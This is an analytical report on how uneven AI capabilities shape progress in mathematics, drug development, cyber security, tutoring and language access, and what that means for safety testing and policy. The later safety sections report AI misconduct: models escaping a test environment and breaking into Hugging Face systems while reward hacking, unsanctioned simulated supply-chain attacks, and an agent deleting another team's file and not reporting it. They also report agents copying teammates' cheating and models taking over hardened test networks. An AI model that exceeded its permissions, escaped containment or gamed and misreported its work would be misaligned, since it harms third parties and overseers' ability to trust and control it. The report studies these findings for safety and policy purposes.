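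Mathematicians' reading time now limits how quickly new proofs can be absorbed. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts included code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. That left roughly 400 for people to read, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Someone also has to confirm that a checked statement means what the paper claims. AI is speeding up the conversion of proofs into checkable form, but this doesn't give mathematicians more time to understand the results. Dozens of agents at the company Axiom Math took 24 days to convert the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages.

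A new theorem benefits anyone who can use it, but only OpenAI could decide which problems its unreleased model would try. Some researchers were set back, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which no longer supports them.

Medicine is much slower, even when AI performs well. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein it acts on. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

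Insilico's scientists reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that they took about 18 months to go from choosing a target protein to selecting a drug molecule. They began around 2019, so the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years if the drug is approved on schedule. An AI system that designed the molecule in an afternoon would have shortened the process by about a year and a half.

The trials take most of the time because patients differ so much. In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, too few to rule out luck. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

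n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of patients' results and δ is the true average difference between drug and placebo. If σ is 250 millilitres, each group needs about 68 patients when δ is 120 millilitres and about 272 when δ is 60. A better molecule can therefore make a trial smaller, but it can't shorten the follow-up, which usually lasts about a year in trials of drugs for lung scarring.

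AI might help medicine more by choosing better drug candidates than by producing more of them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If that fell to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no step became faster. If AI only produces more candidates, they will compete for the same hospitals and volunteers, and companies that can afford large trials will gain most. Patients with diseases that often kill within a few years, such as pulmonary fibrosis, lose most from the wait for trials.

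### Breaking into networks and repairing them

Hacking resembles mathematics in that an attacker finds out almost at once whether an attempt has worked. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks completely. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

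The AI Security Institute took five months to build Zero Energy, its hardest network. It has stronger defences, and its designers left no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

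| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the cost is so low that an attacker could try again if a run failed.

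The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had planned. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

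The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can take over a hardened network from the inside. It is weaker evidence that a model can break in from outside, which the institute plans to test separately. It also doesn't show whether a model could avoid people looking for it.

AI systems' hacking ability is uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, though Sol did only slightly better, so defenders can't assume that a weakness is safe because people find it difficult to exploit.

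Defenders can use the same skills. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, fixing bugs first in some of them. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert time. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. But a proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly configured server.

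That is a serious limitation, because many attacks need no new flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four developers reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers often used cheap models that anyone can download.

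AI has already sped up the discovery and repair of flaws. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a repair protects nobody until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The number of known but unpatched flaws in an organisation's systems is, on average:

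unpatched flaws = new fixes per week × weeks taken to install them

Suppose a company needs 50 new fixes a week and takes four weeks to install each one. At any time it has 200 known, unpatched flaws. If AI triples the number of fixes needed, that total rises to 600, and the company would have to install each fix within about nine days to get back to 200. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. At six hours per fix, the company would have about five unpatched flaws at a time.

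Organisations whose software updates automatically can come close to this. A cloud provider can replace a faulty server while the others keep running. A hospital with old scanners may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update, and a water company may not be able to stop its pumps to install one. Small businesses often have nobody responsible for updates. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, which suggests those with the oldest systems and smallest budgets have the most to lose.

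Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, because a faulty automatic repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, while a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Large institutions have an advantage in cyber defence too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence, and OpenAI gives a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to security professionals it has vetted.

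How long defenders have to catch up depends partly on how soon models that anyone can download gain similar abilities. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier at hacking, and the AI Security Institute later found a smaller gap. If the 2025 gap held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between spring and summer 2027, and many hospitals and utilities would struggle to replace old equipment by then. The institute warns that its measurements don't predict how quickly downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

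### Three tutoring trials, three results

Language models can explain school mathematics at any hour for almost nothing, but three tutoring trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reported a substantial gain, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reported a small gain, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a loss.

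| Trial | Effect, in standard deviations | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary mathematics, 8 weeks | +0.26 | Stronger students most |
| Tennessee, remedial mathematics, 2 years | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | No clear difference between groups |
| A US university, 30 instructors | −0.37 (final grades) | Sections without the tutor did better |

In Sierra Leone, Google and its partners randomly assigned 48 classrooms with 1,763 students either to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons or to continue as usual. Teachers in both groups received the same training. In the AI lessons, the teacher explained the aims, had pairs of students work with Gemini on a shared device, led a discussion and summed up. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. An outside organisation designed and scored the tests, a useful safeguard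 in a trial of Google's own product. The gain in test scores would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained much more. For a student *z* standard deviations above or below average at the start, the estimated effect is:

effect = 0.258 + 0.195 · z

A student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. If the relationship stays linear, the benefit disappears at 1.3 standard deviations below average. Google doesn't expect more accurate models or clearer explanations alone to fix this, and suspects that the main barriers are motivation, reading and familiarity with computers.

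In the Tennessee trial, students who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo one click away. They learned a little more than students in other grades at the same schools, who had the usual remedial sessions, but only about as much as would be expected from earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all tried the tutor at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

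Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement was the limiting factor. In late January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students in the programme had about as many conversations with it in spring as in autumn.

Model ability doesn't explain these results well. For most of the trial, the Sierra Leone classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model far behind today's best. A better tutor might have persuaded more Tennessee students to use it, but it couldn't have helped with questions they never asked. *StudentBench* (2026) is a fairer test of ability because its students actually had tutoring sessions. It found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for an American graduate admissions test.

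Part of the difference between the trials comes from what was available without AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an extra source of explanations may be worth more there. In Tennessee, the comparison group had small-group teaching and often other practice software.

AI tools improved university students' learning in a larger trial, which contradicts any suggestion from the university result that AI tutors harm older students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes. The instructors made practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that asked questions before giving answers. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers averaged by class, and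 by 0.32 when they averaged by student. Liu and colleagues measured final grades, which aren't directly comparable with these exam scores. Even so, the contrast is hard to explain by what models can do, since both trials involved university students and recent AI.

No simple rule has emerged for how students should use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary access raised undergraduates' test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a gain that lasted at least a week. It also reviews an experiment in which structured prompts raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations while unstructured use had almost no effect, and another in which neither kind of access helped. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), students with unrestricted access did better than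 those who had to read alone first.

Schools can get large gains from older technology if they organise its use. In India, staff scheduled and supervised weekly practice on Khan Academy, raising its use from 7 to 47 minutes a week. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks, with gains at every level of achievement. The increase was nearly twice that in Sierra Leone, but took almost four times as long. Badly organised use can do harm even when only the teacher has the AI. FutureEd reports a trial in which students whose teachers had an AI assistant felt less motivated, and students of the weaker teachers also did worse in their final exams.

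### Languages and countries

Gaps between languages come more directly from the models. Pre-training depends on text, and people have published far more of it in English or Spanish than in Yoruba, although tens of millions of people speak it. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, so any difference in scores had to come from language. Scores in the least-resourced languages were up to 24.3 percentage points lower than in the best-resourced ones.

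The gap is shrinking, at least on tests of this kind. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 84% in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba on a professionally translated test of general knowledge. GPT-5, from 2025, scored about 91% and 81%, so the gap fell from 22 points to 10 in little more than a year. But GPT-5 still got more questions wrong in Yoruba (about 19%) than the older GPT-4o did in Spanish (about 16%).

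The gap narrowed partly because Spanish scores were already near the test's maximum. Translated questions also leave out much of what people need. *Global MMLU* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that 85% of the questions requiring geographic knowledge in the widely used English test behind many of these comparisons concerned North America or Europe. A model could do well on a Yoruba translation of the test and still answer questions about Nigerian land law poorly.

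Using an AI system can also cost more in some languages. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word in English but only part of a letter in some scripts. OpenAI's launch material for GPT-4o compared one short passage in many languages. With the previous system, the Gujarati version took 145 tokens and the English one 27, so a Gujarati speaker would have paid 5.4 times as much. For GPT-4o, a fairly simple change by the developer cut the figures to 33 and 24, and the ratio to 1.4.

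Income differences are harder to remove. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4% of a $5,000 monthly income and 20% of a $100 monthly income. People also need a device, electricity and an internet connection. The students in Sierra Leone got access through the trial and still had to share devices.

Use of AI follows these differences. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's a fifth. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, from January 2026, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% elsewhere. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, but the ratio stayed at about 1.75. Use was therefore growing at nearly the same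 proportional rate in both groups, and poorer countries showed no sign of catching up.

Microsoft researchers tried to separate the effects of language and wealth on AI use in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra and colleagues, 2025). After adjusting for economic and demographic differences, they found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower in countries whose main languages have little training text (about 8% instead of 10%, for example). The adjustment may miss other differences between countries, but the result suggests that models that work better in these languages would close only a minor part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries, because that gap is much larger than 20%.

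### What better models would change

If the remaining gaps in AI models' capabilities closed, language communities would see the largest direct change. A Yoruba speaker who already had a phone and an internet connection would get answers as good as an English speaker's, but people without a phone or connection would gain nothing. Most differences between countries in AI use come from income and access.

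Mathematics moved far ahead of other sciences in 2026 because AI models are exceptionally good at it, and computers can check the answers. Uneven ability explains much less about the pace of progress in medicine, where even perfectly designed drugs would still have to wait for patients, hospitals and regulators. In security, the sudden danger comes from models' exceptional ability in that field, but the organisations most at risk are those that can't install security fixes quickly. Better models could find and fix more flaws for them, but would also make unpatched flaws easier to attack. Education depends least on further progress in AI, because the trials' results differed mainly according to how schools and students used the AI tutors. A school that wants better results can therefore start by changing its lessons.

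## What uneven capability implies for safety testing and policy

Whether an uneven AI system is more dangerous than an even one depends largely on who supplies the abilities it lacks. Morris and colleagues give an argument for each view and call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks.

One argument is that uneven capabilities make an AI system safer, because it can't carry out a complicated plan without people to fill in for its weaknesses. While they do this, they can notice a problem and stop it. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a system is less likely to escape human control than one with more even capabilities. But a system may also gain a very strong skill without the judgement to use it safely. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that followed orders too literally. A system with superhuman coding skill and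 little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

### Who fills the gaps

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a harmful plan needs four abilities and fails if any one of them fails. Two systems average 80% across the four, but one is equally good at all of them and the other is much weaker at one.

| System | Success rates on the four abilities | Plan succeeds, acting alone | Plan succeeds if a person does the weakest part at 95% |
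|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41% | 49% |
| Uneven | 100%, 100%, 100%, 20% | 20% | 95% |

The even system is twice as likely as the uneven one to succeed alone, but when each has an accomplice, the uneven system is nearly twice as likely to succeed. Gaps in capability therefore protect more against a system acting by itself than against a person who wants to misuse it.

A gap in a model's abilities also protects only against plans that require the missing ability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a hardened-network test in which both models succeeded without human help. The attack took many steps, but nearly all of them were computing work, at which these models are strong, so GPT-6 Astra's trouble with parked cars did not prevent it from succeeding.

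The reassuring argument is stronger for AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but had poor research judgement, so an AI system trying to improve itself would still have needed people. Toner thinks that people and AI may work in teams for a long time. She sees this as a good sign for AI control, which uses some AI systems to monitor and restrain others that nobody fully trusts. But people still have to check the AI's work, and the software company that doubled its code changes kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of them.

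The Golem Problem also has a real example. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a by-product of trying to solve a hacking evaluation. The models seem to have had great skill without judgement, which may mean that they failed to foresee the harm, or that they acted anyway because training had rewarded them for passing tests. OpenAI's report discusses reward hacking and persistence among its lessons, which suggests the second explanation. If so, a model with fewer gaps in its abilities could behave just as badly.

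Later evidence supports this reading. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Every action was simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result concerns what the model attempts, not what the public version could do.

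### A separate threshold for each danger

Developers' safety frameworks name particular dangerous abilities and set a level for each at which severe harm becomes possible. Developers commit to certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on those two models. The report assesses biological threats, hacking and AI self-improvement separately. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open up new routes and needs safeguards even during development.

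A model can cross one of these thresholds with little change in its average score. Suppose a tester scores models on ten abilities and treats 80 out of 100 as the danger level for hacking. Two models start at 50 on everything. The first improves to 95 at hacking and stays at 50 on the rest, which raises its average to 54.5. The second improves to 60 on everything, so its average is 60. Someone watching only the averages would worry about the second model, although only the first has crossed the threshold.

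Thresholds miss any danger that nobody put on the list. Morris and colleagues would therefore track a model's general level of capability as well as its peaks. Planning an attack takes reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together, and they expect a higher general level to make new peaks more likely. The unplanned rise in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill is an example of such a peak.

### Publishing profiles

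Morris and colleagues propose that developers publish a standard profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. A profile could show combinations that matter for safety, such as a model that is very persuasive but often wrong, or one that is good at hacking and whose safeguards are easy to bypass with prompts. Governments could then watch which abilities are rising fastest and strengthen the sectors most at risk. Their example is a sudden improvement in finding software flaws, which could endanger power grids or banks before defences are ready.

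How much warning a test gives depends on what it measures. On the AI Security Institute's hardest network, success rates stayed at zero until GPT-6 Astra reached 100%. Counting the steps each model completed might have shown progress earlier, if successive models were getting further before they failed.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles might confuse ordinary users, and that a profile of the bare model may matter less than one of the finished product, with its tools and interface. They think unevenness will probably last, but accept that it could end if a sufficiently advanced system learned to remove its own weaknesses. No one has shown that their measures predict harm. For safety purposes, the single-number index is the weakest part of the proposal, because clipping hides growth in a system's strongest capabilities. The separate scores are worth publishing even if the index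 is useless, though developers might train for whatever the profile measures, as Sutskever suspects they already do with benchmarks.

### Models also differ in how they behave

A capability profile shows what a model can do, but models with similar abilities may behave very differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

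| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 25 scenarios of equal weight, a model that cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario, and never on the others, would score 0.8%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored the same 4.1% as Fable 5.2, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large for this kind of uncertainty to explain.

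Models rank differently on different safety tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. A company whose agents read email from strangers might therefore choose a different model from one whose agents work only on its own code. A single safety score would hide these differences, just as a single capability score hides where a model is unusually strong.

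A safeguard that scores well in testing can still fail against repeated attempts. Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4%, against 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough. The lower rate gives the developer more time to notice and block the account, which makes monitoring as important as the safeguard itself.

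Tests of single agents may also understate how often agents cheat in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that deploys hundreds of agents together would need a cheating rate for the whole group, which Gray Swan's test does not provide.

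### Laws for developers or rules for each use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires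 its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

Kerry and Mishra want governments to plan by sector instead. They point out that bias, misinformation and copyright disputes were problems on the internet before language models existed. They also worry that a policy built around language models could draw money away from robotics, vision and scientific computing. Their essay is mainly about national strategy rather than legal rules, but the same reasoning favours regulators who know a particular use of AI.

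| Problem | Laws on large general-purpose models | Rules by sector or use |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model becomes far better at hacking | The developer has to assess the risk and publish its approach | No sector regulator oversees the model before release |
| Robotaxis drive into closed freeway lanes | Do not apply | California restricted Waymo's permit |
| A program ranks job applicants unfairly | Mostly do not apply | Employment and discrimination law applies |
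| A small specialised model gains a dangerous biological skill | The model may fall below the threshold | Cover uses such as drug trials, but seldom the model's release |

Sector rules therefore work well for catching gaps, which usually do harm only when someone relies on a system for a particular job, but poorly for catching peaks that anyone can use to attack any sector. Banking and water regulators would each see attacks on their own industry, but neither could order a developer to test the model used in the attacks.

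Laws based on computing power catch general models with dangerous peaks, but they have the same weakness as an average score, because the total amount of training gives no information about what the training was for. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. As a precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, but another developer might include them. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones, so a rule for biological models would fit the risk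 better.

The two approaches can be combined, as the European law already does by adding separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education. If general-purpose models continue to absorb specialised ones, sector regulators will increasingly depend on information that only the developer of the underlying model has. Laws on developers could require them to share it.

### Should protective uses wait for better models?

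Because AI's abilities may not improve at the same pace, Toner wants people to push protective uses of AI, such as safety research and cyber defence, as hard as they can now. She hopes that early effort will make these uses strengths of AI rather than weaknesses.

One argument for delaying defensive projects is that waiting saves money. Suppose a project costs $10 million today but would cost $4 million in a year because better models could do more of the work. If the project would prevent an attack that does $200 million of damage, starting now is worth the extra $6 million only if the chance of that attack during the year is above 3% (6/200).

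Unevenness weakens this reply in two ways. Attackers' abilities may arrive first, which raises the chance of an attack. The saving is also less certain. If there is only a 50% chance that models will improve at this particular work, and no saving otherwise, the expected saving falls to $3 million and the break-even chance to 1.5%.

Some protective work can wait, such as writing a security proof, which a better model may soon do for a fraction of today's cost. Replacing a hospital's old scanners takes years however capable models are, so delaying it saves little. Toner's hope that early effort will make models especially good at protective tasks is more doubtful. Developers can do this where results can be checked well automatically, as in finding and repairing software flaws, but much safety research can't be checked this way. Spending money now on ways to grade that research is a better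 investment than paying today's agents to write papers, because it could help future models as well as present ones.

### Help for workers

Labour policy has a similar timing problem, because nobody knows whether job losses will stay in a few groups or spread. If they stay in a few groups, governments can target help at those groups. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37.1 million Americans work in highly exposed jobs. About 70% of them are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to find other work. But 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have few savings, narrow skills or few local job options, or are near the end of their careers. Women make up 86% of this group.

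Paying $10,000 to each of those 6.1 million workers would cost $61 billion, while paying it to everyone in highly exposed jobs would cost $371 billion. But the cheaper programme would have missed many of the people affected so far. The decline in the payroll data is among workers aged 22 to 25, whereas the workers Manning and colleagues identify are vulnerable partly because they are older.

The United States has tried targeted help before, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a long-running programme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade (Equitable Growth, 2026). To qualify, a group of workers had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. A similar test for AI would be hard to meet, because economists with payroll records for millions of people still can't tell how much of the decline AI caused, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no layoff to show. Insurance that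 covers any job loss avoids the need to prove the cause. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes a costed scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

If the effects are broad, retraining helps less, because workers would be leaving one shrinking occupation for another. Policy would then have to influence how companies use AI, or share the gains through taxes and benefits. Brookings (2026) argues that developers and employers invest too little in AI that extends workers' skills, and considers nine remedies, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and investment in health care and education. These measures would take years to change which products companies build, so they suit a slow, broad change better than a sudden one.

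Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not justify delay. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequently collecting data on AI use and job changes, and preparing responses that governments can start quickly. Those data should include hiring by age and occupation, because a programme that began only when layoffs rose would have done nothing for the young Americans whom employers have stopped recruiting.
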